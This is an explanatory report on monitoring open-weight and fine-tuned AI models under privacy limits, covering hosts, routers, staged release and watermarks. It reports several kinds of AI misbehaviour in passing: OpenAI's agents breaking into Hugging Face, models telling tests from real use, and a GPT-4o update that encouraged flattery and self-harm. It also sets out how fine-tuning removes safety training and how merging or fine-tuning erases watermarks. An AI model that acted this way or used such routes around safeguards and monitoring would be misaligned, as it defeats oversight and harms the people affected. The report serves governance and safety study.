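# Monitoring open-weight and fine-tuned AI models under privacy and access constraints

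## What a developer can no longer see once a model is released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a user's input. They are stored in ordinary files that people can copy. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI have all published models in this form. The developer of a closed model keeps the files on machines it controls and can see the requests customers send there. A developer that publishes the weights can't see requests sent to copies running on other people's machines, so anyone who wants to know how people use the model, or what harm it does, has to find out in other ways.

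"Open-weight" is a weaker claim than "open-source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that open source traditionally means public code, data and methods, whereas many "open" AI releases withhold the training data or part of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, but they can still modify it, which is what matters for safety.

The usual way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of tax law, but it can also weaken the model's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending or noticing it. A model made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or editing an existing model is a derivative of that model.

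Other organisations often stand between the developer and the user. A deployer, such as a bank with an internal assistant, runs a model for its own purposes or offers it to others. A host either stores model files for download, as Hugging Face does, or runs models on its own machines for customers. A host that runs models for customers is called an inference provider.

Monitoring means measuring how a model behaves and how people use it after release, continuously or by sampling. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. This definition of an incident is loose because laws and public databases use different criteria, so the same event may count in one database but not another.

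### The ladder of access

How much anyone can observe depends on where the model runs. The developer can observe the most when people use the model through its own interface, which may be a chat application or an API, the service through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. Every conversation passes through the developer's servers, so the developer holds the logs, subject to whatever it has promised customers about keeping them. It can check who a customer is, filter requests and close accounts that break its rules. It can also withdraw the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm.

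Even when a deployer builds a product on the API and the developer receives the text of the requests, the developer does not learn what the deployer does with the answers or who reads them.

A developer knows less about the model it is serving when a customer has fine-tuned it through the developer's own service. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains a private version of the model on them and runs it on its own machines. The developer still holds the logs, and now the training examples as well. It can reject a dataset, suspend the customer, or shut off both the fine-tuned version and the original model. However, its safety tests describe the model as it was before the customer altered it. A customer with bad intentions can also disguise harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues list detecting such data reliably as an open technical problem for these services.

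At the third rung, a third-party inference provider downloads the open weights, runs them and sells access, so users' conversations go to the provider instead of the developer. In the benchmark data of the research group Epoch AI, for instance, Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, appears once under its plain name and once as served by the provider Fireworks. The provider can filter conversations or drop a customer, but it may not keep a log. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise to keep no copy of what passes through, and *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that people with secret test questions may choose such providers for Chinese open models to keep the questions from leaking. A provider can also withdraw the model from its catalogue, but its customers can then use the same weights through a competitor.

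When a company runs a model on its own private server, no outsider handles the requests or responses. This is a growing business. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes new open models that companies can run on their own servers, and names the finance company Ramp and the accounting firm EY as already tuning Nvidia's models for financial documents. The company running the model holds whatever logs it chooses to keep, and only it can restrict its staff, add a filter or replace the model. The original developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to install it, but can't make them do so.

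The last case is an offline laptop, where the user is also the deployer. Nothing leaves the machine, the software and its settings determine whether a log exists, and only the user can intervene or remove the model. This case no longer concerns only hobbyists. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI systems within a year of those systems' appearance.

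A popular open-weight model can run on all five rungs at the same time. Strict rules on the developer's own service therefore bind only the people who use that service, and a user whom the developer bans can run the same weights at home the next day.

### Why open weights are hard to manage

Casper and colleagues, who include staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models), trace the difficulty to a handful of properties, one of which concerns filters. Developers of closed models use separate programs to block dangerous requests and answers. A developer can publish such a filter with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. Still, the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says optional filters prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give downstream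 companies something to build into their products.

Safeguards inside the weights are only slightly harder to remove. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Researchers have designed defences against this and often report that they survive thousands of hostile training examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best survived only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one update of the weights. In a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found that keeping dangerous material out of the original training data could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as adding defences afterwards. But even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.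 Thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately removed are already in circulation, and modified open image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

A developer also cannot recall a model once others have copies of its weights. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update because it held every copy. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025 that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A repository can delete the file, and the UK AI Security Institute thinks this is worth doing because it slows the spread, but existing copies keep working. Licences do not make up for the inability to recall a model either. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's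 licence expressly forbade.

Once a model is released, nobody observes its use centrally, and this matters more for monitoring than any other property of open models. A download count records how often people fetched a file, but not how many of them ran the model or for what. Derivatives make monitoring harder because a model may pass through several people or organizations in several countries before it reaches a user. Any of them can introduce a fault, and afterwards it is hard to say who should answer for it. Methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights could recover some of this history, but developers seem to give them little attention. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, one (gpt-oss) reported tests of what happens after tampering, and none mentioned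 tracing, though developers may do work that they do not report.

This loss of visibility is more urgent because open models trail closed ones by only months. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, measured on an index that combines many capability tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a roughly similar figure for a single model, placing Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December. The true lag may be longer, because open models appear to do better on public tests than on private ones. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared the two and suggests that public tests may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even if the lag is eight months, a closed developer's filters and account checks can keep a new capability under supervision for only about that long before something comparable is available without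 them.

How much harm this loss of visibility adds is a separate question. Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

### What openness gives in return

Many deployers choose an open model because the developer gets no log of their conversations. A company that runs the weights itself can put confidential material into the model without sharing it with anyone else. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which turns call recordings into text on a single graphics processor so that banks can keep customers' voice data in-house. The same reasoning applies to a clinic or a law firm. Any scheme that lets the developer see these conversations again takes away the privacy that the deployer wanted.

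Open release also helps research. Through an API, an outside scientist can do little more than send requests and read answers. With the weights, the scientist can examine the model's internal computations, modify it, and measure how dangerous an attacker could make it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1, a model close to the best of its time, made this kind of independent safety research possible. Open release therefore makes the model easier to study, though it hides how people use it. The developer of a closed model has a better view of its use, but outsiders have to take much of what that developer reports on trust.

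Open weights also spread control. The UK AI Security Institute, which works on preventing misuse, calls open models "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and lists lower market concentration among their benefits. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some models might concentrate large amounts of power if their developers kept them closed.

The economic case for open-weight models is plausible but has little direct evidence. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of these models, so they relied on estimates for related practices. A European Commission study attributed €65–95 billion a year of EU output to open science, and an econometric study estimated that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run. Publishing a model without its data or full code differs somewhat from both practices, so the figures are evidence only that this general kind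 of sharing can bring economic benefits.

Supporters of open models also argue that openness helps people defend against attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to protect itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes that a system that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which a hospital cannot do. The episode supports Delangue's narrower point that a capable defender benefits from a model it can run itself, but most organisations lack Hugging Face's engineers.

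### What practitioners say they cannot see

The broadest official survey of the monitoring problem comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outside specialists and a large one for the members of its AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted what it had read and heard into six categories of monitoring:

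| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the service stay up and consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Where is it open to attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and directives? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

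The survey's material is expert opinion. Nobody recorded the workshops, the quotations come from notes, and the literature search stopped at June 2025, so the survey can show which problems practitioners run into but not how often.

What can be monitored at each rung of the ladder depends on the category. A company with a private server can check whether its model still works and whether the service stays up. Misuse and large-scale effects are harder to detect, because a pattern may appear only across many deployers, and on the lower rungs no one sees more than one. Rao and colleagues list the downstream effects of open-weight models as a barrier under large-scale impacts, and quote one participant as saying, "Open-weight models are harder to monitor and impossible to retract." They say little more about this because they limited the survey to single AI systems and the components that interact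 directly with them, which left out how models spread and how that affects society. That simplification is tolerable for closed models, but it omits much of what a monitor would want to know about open ones.

They describe a shortage of information at every level, even for closed models. Citing earlier research, they note that developers do not know how their models are used unless deployers collect that information and pass it on. Hosts and providers each have only part of the information. Employers do not know which AI services their staff use on personal accounts and devices. Access to training data also matters. In one exercise they cite, teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. Many open-weight models are released without their training data.

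The information people do have is also hard to share. Workshop participants asked what information should pass between developers, users and those in between, and when. They did not know where to report odd model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and they complained that incident monitoring relies on news reports. Organisations have little incentive to report their own incidents. Some could not share their records even if they wanted to, because activity logs may contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent, and because they have promised business customers confidentiality.

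## Who can still observe use: hosts, fine-tuning services and deployers

Many requests to open-weight models still pass through a company's machines, because the largest models are too big to run at home. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights need about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most people who want to use such a model must rent either access to it or the machines to run it on, and the company they rent from can see some of what they do.

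Small models can run on a consumer graphics card, without a hosting company. Models of this size catch up with the best systems within about a year, so hosts see most of the use of a new capability only for a limited time.

### Inference providers, routers and cloud companies

An inference provider has to process the text of a request to answer it, and the key sent with the request identifies the customer's account. The provider can then keep two kinds of record. The first is metadata, which covers the time, the account, the model and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The provider needs most of this metadata for billing. The second is the content of the conversation, which the provider needs after answering only for purposes such as investigating abuse or repairing faults. The provider's contract with the customer determines how long it keeps the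 content and when its staff may read it, so two providers running the same open model can differ in whether they keep a searchable record of conversations at all.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider deletes the content of each request and answer once it has sent the answer. It can still run an automatic filter on the request before then, but it cannot search past content. If it learns that a fraud ring has been splitting its work into harmless-looking requests, it cannot check the past month for the same pattern to find the other accounts involved, and can only watch for the pattern from then on. It also cannot check what its filter missed, or give an investigator the conversation behind an incident. The provider may still keep metadata, which would show a sudden jump in an account's traffic but not what the traffic was about. A customer or regulator needs to read the contract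 to know whether "zero" covers metadata and whether the provider may keep content that its filter flags.

Even a complete log may not show which model gave an answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored seven model hosts on four points of disclosure. Six, including Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Together AI, met three of the four, and Fireworks AI met two. The missing disclosures were mostly about changes the host makes to a model, such as quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), and changes passed down from the developer. The paper also examined nine developers' own services, none of which published enough for an outsider to match the model being served to the one in its safety evaluation. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. One researcher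 did the scoring from public documents and a colleague audited the evidence, so the results describe only what companies disclose, not what they do internally. Incident reporting depends on that disclosure. If a report names only a model and a host, the fault may have occurred in a compressed version with an extra filter, and nobody else will be able to reproduce it.

A routing service adds another company to the chain. OpenRouter, the best documented example, gives customers one account for hundreds of models and forwards each request to a provider that runs the chosen model. Both companies handle the text, and a provider's promise not to keep it does not bind the router. If one provider bans a customer who then moves to another through the same router, the router can link the customer's activity at both, while each provider sees only its own part.

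How much a cloud company can observe depends on which of two services the customer buys. When the company offers a catalogue of ready-to-use models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, it is an inference provider and handles the text. When it rents out bare machines on which the customer installs the weights, it knows who the customer is, which machines they rent and for how long, and how much data moves in and out, but it does not ordinarily read what happens inside the machine. A customer who rents enough graphics processors to hold a 750-gigabyte model stands out in the billing records, but the company can't tell from those records whether the customer is running GLM-5.3 or training a weather model.

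### What OpenRouter's traffic shows

The largest published study of open-weight use comes from such a router. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from billions of requests over about two years, though most of the analysis concerns the 13 months to November 2025. Each record contained the time, model, provider, number of tokens in and out, speed, and details such as whether the model had called an outside tool. They took the customer's country from the billing address and had no access to the text of any conversation.

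To find out what people used the models for, the researchers relied on labels that OpenRouter had produced separately. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and responses. The classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assigned it to categories such as programming or roleplaying games. The researchers dropped labels in which the classifier had less than 50% confidence. OpenRouter classifies prompts only from customers who have agreed to it, and gives them a discount. OpenRouter says the text stays in memory only while the classifier runs and that the process outputs only total counts.

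Open-weight models accounted for about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks, and averaged 13.0% over the year, while open models from elsewhere averaged 13.7%. The open-weight share jumped when a strong new model came out and stayed up afterwards. Aubakirova and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people were using the models for real work and not just trying them.

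About 52% of the open-weight tokens went to roleplay, and another 15–20% to programming. Roleplay here includes interactive stories, games, conversations with invented characters, and anything the classifier labelled as adult content. A monitoring scheme designed around hackers would therefore focus on the smaller part of this traffic. The more common risks might come from long, personal conversations, such as a user becoming dependent on a character or a child reaching sexual material, but the labels are too broad to show how often either happens.

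OpenRouter's traffic is less representative of how people use language models than the study claims. It leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own machines. The study acknowledges this gap when discussing small models, whose share on OpenRouter fell during the year but whose total use may still have grown, because people so often run them at home. The traffic also leaves out companies that buy directly from a provider or a cloud company, which may well include most large, regulated firms.

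The labels come from people who accepted a discount in exchange for some privacy, and people with something to hide are probably less likely to accept. The classifier also processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a request. The average prompt had grown to more than 6,000 tokens, or about 24,000 characters at the usual four characters per token, so 1,000 characters is about 4% of it.

Sampling also misses rare events. If one request in a million involved serious misuse, a billion requests would contain 1,000 cases, and a 0.25% sample would pick up two or three of them. The classifier would probably label those as programming or science, since its categories describe subjects rather than intentions. A traffic study like this one is good evidence of what most people do with hosted open models, but it provides almost no evidence about the few users who matter most to a safety monitor.

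### Deployers see what happens next

A deployer can learn what happened after the model answered, which a host or router cannot. For example, a company that offers a homework tutor built on an open model knows roughly how old its pupils are, receives complaints, and can ask a teacher whether a wrong explanation did any harm. The inference provider behind the tutor has at most the text of the conversations. If a zero-retention contract means the provider keeps nothing, the deployer's own log may be the only record, and the deployer may be the only party able to investigate an incident.

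A deployer sees only its own users, so it can miss rare faults. Suppose a fault in a popular model causes a harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations. A deployer with 10,000 conversations a month would see it about once in ten months, and would reasonably attribute it to chance. A hundred such deployers would together see about ten cases a month, enough to recognise a pattern if they could pool what they knew without sharing the conversations.

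Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, and Z.ai jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework argues that once a model's weights are released, identity checks and usage monitoring have to move from the developer to the platforms that distribute the model and the companies that deploy it. It describes these measures as the main controls left, and calls for model adapters, hosts and deployers each to set up their own internal oversight. It also acknowledges that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm. This is a serious gap, because monitoring costs money and may turn up evidence against the company that pays for it, so a deployer with no clear duty to monitor has good reason not to monitor closely.

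### What a fine-tuning service can check

Companies that train models for customers on their own machines can inspect the training data, test the finished model and watch how the customer uses it. The US company Thinking Machines Lab runs one such service, called Tinker. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which the company published in July 2026, describes Tinker's role in the release of new models.

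Inspecting the fine-tuning data will catch a customer who uploads a large file of plainly harmful instructions, but it is less effective against a careful one. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training, and a customer could scatter that many through a much larger ordinary dataset. They also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, a case where inspection would find nothing harmful in the data.

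The purpose of the data can be just as hard to judge. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government contest on AI and cybersecurity fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws, and that OpenAI fine-tuned its own open models into classifiers that detect policy violations. Training data for either project would probably contain the material an inspector is looking for. Tinker also lets customers write their own loss function, the formula that scores the model's output during training. A model can learn to imitate a set of examples or to avoid them, depending on the formula, so an inspector who reads only the examples may not know which.

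Testing the finished model avoids this problem because it measures the model's behavior directly, whatever data the customer used. The service can give the original and fine-tuned versions the same harmful requests and compare how often each refuses. But tests can't prove that a model is incapable of something it didn't do during testing. Tse and colleagues therefore treat ordinary question-and-answer tests as a lower bound on how badly a model might behave, and add that advanced models are increasingly able to tell a test from real use. A drop in refusals may also be what the customer legitimately wanted, for example if the customer is a hospital or a security firm.

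A service can avoid some of this work by testing the worst case once, before it offers a model to customers. Thinking Machines did something similar before it released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests, then measured their performance on dangerous tasks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that they gave an attacker no help beyond what existing open models already gave. If a model fine-tuned this way isn't especially dangerous, the service has less reason to worry about each customer's version. However, the result holds only for the training that Thinking Machines tried, and a customer with specialised data might produce a more dangerous model.

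Monitoring later use is probably the strongest of these checks, because it shows what people do with the model. Contracts on data retention limit it, as they do at any other host, and it ends if the service lets the customer take the trained weights away. If the original model is open, a customer who doesn't want to be monitored can instead download the weights and train them on rented machines. Checks at fine-tuning services therefore protect a closed model much better than an open one.

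### Staged release as a period of observation

This difference gives a developer a reason to wait before releasing the weights. Until then, every request runs on machines that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can monitor use. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. A small group can send requests to the model first, then the public can do so under monitoring, and the weights may be released at the end. A hosted fine-tuning service fits before that last stage, because it lets people change the model while the developer can still withdraw it.

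The developer should learn something different from each step. Early access for defenders shows which weaknesses the model can find and gives them time to repair their systems. Fine-tuning access lets vetted defenders build tools to detect and block attacks. Vetted safety researchers who can examine the model's internals learn how easily its safeguards can be removed. Monitored public access shows what ordinary and hostile users try to do, before anyone can remove the controls. Thinking Machines does not treat open weights as the automatic end of the process. It leaves the hardest questions open, including how to measure whether the outside world is ready and what evidence should justify moving to the next step. Without a standard for that evidence, a developer under commercial pressure can call almost any result sufficient.

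Z.ai put a short version of the idea into practice with GLM-5.3. The model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Z.ai acknowledges in the model card that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn real software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. According to the framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, selected security partners first tried the model in controlled settings, then wider access followed through an API, and the weights came out once the safety evaluations and release preparations were complete.

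During this period Z.ai had safeguards that it could not rely on later. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* lists systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to refuse malicious tasks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) says that Anthropic, a competitor, later reported weakening the refusals while the model kept most of its ordinary abilities. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai, so his praise for the company is not independent.

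Two weeks of observation can reveal a good deal about what the model can do, because skilled partners can spend the time using it to attack test systems. It reveals much less about misuse. Z.ai chose its first partners because it trusted them, so their good behaviour doesn't indicate how others will behave.

Wider access gives better evidence, but even a clean result can't rule out misuse. By a standard statistical rule, a developer that examines *n* independent conversations and finds no misuse can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million clean conversations, the rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 cases over a billion later conversations. The calculation assumes that the developer recognises misuse whenever it occurs and that later users resemble the early ones. The second assumption is weaker, because an attacker who knows that the weights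 will be public in two weeks has good reason to wait for them rather than risk exposure by using the monitored version.

A staged release is still useful for defense, because a downloaded copy can't exploit flaws that were repaired before release. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But two weeks is a short time for predicting misuse, and after that the developer has to rely mostly on public counts. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones.

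### Inferring misuse from closed models

The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai is meant to make up for some of this loss. It covers a model from the first identification of risks to its governance after release, and at each stage the two organisations ask which safety measures depend on the developer's control. To decide how dangerous a release is, they consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it can do once someone has modified it. They weigh these factors against society's ability to withstand the harm, using judgment rather than a formula. A model in the green zone can be released with ordinary precautions, one in the yellow zone calls for staged or restricted release, and one in the red zone should stay unreleased. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, other organisations have to limit the damage.

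Detecting such a mistake requires some form of monitoring, and Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals. A developer can look at abuse of comparable closed models, whose operators hold logs, and infer what people may be doing with downloaded ones. It can examine modified versions that people publish on open repositories. It can also join other organisations in sharing early warnings and responding to incidents. Tse and colleagues say these methods "do not close the visibility gap" but can reveal some kinds of misuse.

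Inferring open-model use from closed-model logs is the most tempting of these inferences, because the logs already exist, but it deserves the most suspicion. OpenRouter's figures show that users of open and closed models do different things even on the same service. In late 2025, programming made up more than half of all tokens on the platform but only 15–20% of open-weight tokens. If open models had a third of the traffic, programming must have made up roughly two-thirds of closed-model tokens. The figures cover slightly different weeks, so this estimate is approximate, but that can't explain such a wide gap. An estimate of open-model use based on closed-model logs would have overstated programming and missed most of the roleplay.

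People who run models on their own machines probably differ even more. Many do it for confidentiality, such as a clinic with patient records, and may be less likely to misuse a model than the average chatbot customer. Others do it because they expect to be caught elsewhere. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on online forums trading ways around GLM-5.2's limits, and notes that OpenAI would probably detect and ban an attacker who used ChatGPT. Closed-model logs can't show which of these groups is larger.

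Bans can even make a closed service's logs misleading. Suppose 1,000 people use the service for fraud. It improves its detection and bans 400 of them, of whom 300 switch to a downloaded model and 100 stop. The number of fraudsters in the logs falls by 40%, but the true number falls by only 10%. An analyst who assumed the service was representative of all use would overstate the fall, because most of the banned users moved to a model the service can't observe.

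Closed-model logs are a poor guide to how much open models are misused, but a better guide to the kinds of misuse to expect. If criminals have found a way to use a closed model for a certain type of fraud, others can probably do the same with an open model of similar ability. Since open models trail closed ones by several months, abuse on a closed service can warn defenders of what will soon be possible without supervision. But a kind of misuse that never appears in closed-model logs may still occur with open models. The closed service may block it, or it may require a change to the weights that no customer of that service can make.

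Forums reveal some of what attackers say to one another, and investigations after an attack can reveal the tools they used. In August 2026, for instance, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Published derivatives matter because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and upload the result for people who could not have done it themselves. Anyone watching the repository can find that upload without seeing any conversations, provided they can work out which model it came from.

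## Tracing models and their derivatives without user data

Several kinds of public evidence can help an investigator trace where a published derivative came from and estimate how many similar ones exist. Anyone can inspect the weights, the derivative's page often names the model it came from, and people post text and images they made with it.

### Declared ancestry

The easiest evidence to collect is what uploaders write about their own models. Hugging Face lets them name the parent model and the licence on the model's page. Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) mapped the dependencies between models on the site. Fine-tuning accounted for 50% of the dependencies, adapters for 33%, quantization for 10% and merging for 4%. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a user loads alongside the unchanged original. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them.

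In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how long one kind of declaration lasts. Some developers attach a licence that forbids harmful uses and expect it to cover derivatives, but the notice stays visible only if whoever makes the derivative repeats it. The researchers collected data on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between parent and child models. A program then used each model's licence information to classify whether its use was restricted on ethical grounds. In a human-checked sample, 96% of the models it classed as restricted were restricted, and it found 91% of the restricted models. The researchers started with 1,916 restricted models that had no known parent and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations.

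The share of descendant models that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations. At that rate, about 59% of children would still show it, along with 35% of grandchildren and 20% of great-grandchildren.

Xu and colleagues also assessed whether the public information about a model and its ancestors was enough to decide which restrictions applied. It was enough for only 38% of children, the models one step from their source. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 9% at the seventh, which the researchers call the "governance horizon". The figure for children is more worrying than the later fall, because these models should be the easiest to trace.

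A missing notice doesn't show that anyone broke a licence, or that the restriction no longer applies. Many uploaders never fill in the licence field, and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a finding that 65.0% of models on Hugging Face carry no recognisable licence tag. Most models may never have had a use restriction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with rules on use for 17.8% of the models it examined, and another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

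Ordinary software seems to preserve this information better. In PyPI, the public Python package library, Xu and colleagues found that strict licence terms weakened over the first few steps but did not collapse in the same way. A Python package lists its dependencies in a machine-readable form, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights are modified from its parent's but don't include the parent's name. The comparison is loose because the researchers measured how strict the licences were in PyPI, but whether any restriction was visible on Hugging Face.

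They also modelled two remedies. Having each derived model automatically inherit its parent's licence helps only if the platform enforces the rule almost everywhere, because the original model in some families has no declared licence. Requiring every model to declare a licence, including those with none to inherit, helps even at moderate enforcement. But neither rule would stop an uploader from lying about a model's origin, and tracing such a model requires evidence from the model itself.

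### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model uses those probabilities to pick one. In one widely used scheme, a secret key and the previous token together determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green", and the software makes green tokens more likely. The detector uses the same key to count the green tokens. An unmarked text of *n* tokens should contain about *n*/4 green ones, with a standard deviation of √(*n* × ¼ × ¾). For 200 tokens, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is about 6, so fewer than one unmarked text in 20 will have more than 60.

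Anyone who runs an open model controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave this step out, so the developer has to build the pattern into the weights. One way is to train a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked probabilities, so that it favours green tokens when run normally. Another method, GaussMark, adds small random numbers to some of the weights, and the developer keeps a secret record of them. To test a text, the detector calculates which changes to those weights would make the text more likely, then checks whether these changes correlate with the secret numbers.

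Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, applied both methods to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They altered the marked models in ordinary ways and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens from each. With the detectors set to raise a false alarm on 5% of unmarked texts, they measured these detection rates:

| Change to the marked model | Imitation method | GaussMark |
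|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Pruning (setting half the weights to zero) | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Full fine-tuning on maths, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
| Full fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |

Compression has little effect on watermark detection, since it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite these tests as evidence that quantization and pruning can make watermarks undetectable, but the figures show little effect from either. Merging and fine-tuning do far more damage. When the unwatermarked original made up 90% of the merged model, the detection rate for the imitation method fell to 4%, about what false alarms alone would produce. Fine-tuning is also the most common change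 made to models on Hugging Face. Training an adapter does less damage, at least at first. After 500 steps on web text, the imitation method still had a detection rate of 76%.

These rates apply to single texts. An investigator who has the suspect model can generate as many texts as needed, so a watermark too weak to identify one post found online could still identify the model. At a detection rate of 22%, the detector would flag about 220 of 1,000 texts, compared with about 50 for an unmarked model, and chance would rarely change the unmarked model's count by more than 15. This assumes a false-alarm rate of 5% for the kind of model under test, which the investigator would first have to check on unmarked models.

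More recent work has made watermarks more likely to survive merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) blend the model with its unmarked original at every training step, in random proportions, and train it so that the blend still carries the watermark. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects. *MarkTune* (2025) claims that an improved form of GaussMark is very robust to attacks on open weights, but this is the designers' own assessment.

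Distillation trains a new model on another model's outputs. The new model has its own weights, so it doesn't inherit a watermark hidden in the original model's weights, but it may pick up a watermark in the original's text because it learns from that text. One version of the imitation method works this way, but it deliberately trains the new model on watermarked text. A company that distils a rival's model may mix in other data, which would dilute the watermark.

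Watermarks can also mislead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade them. With an open model, anyone can download it and produce harmful text that carries its watermark, without forging anything. The watermark is therefore evidence of which model produced the text, but not of who ran it.

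### Inferring descent from weights or behaviour

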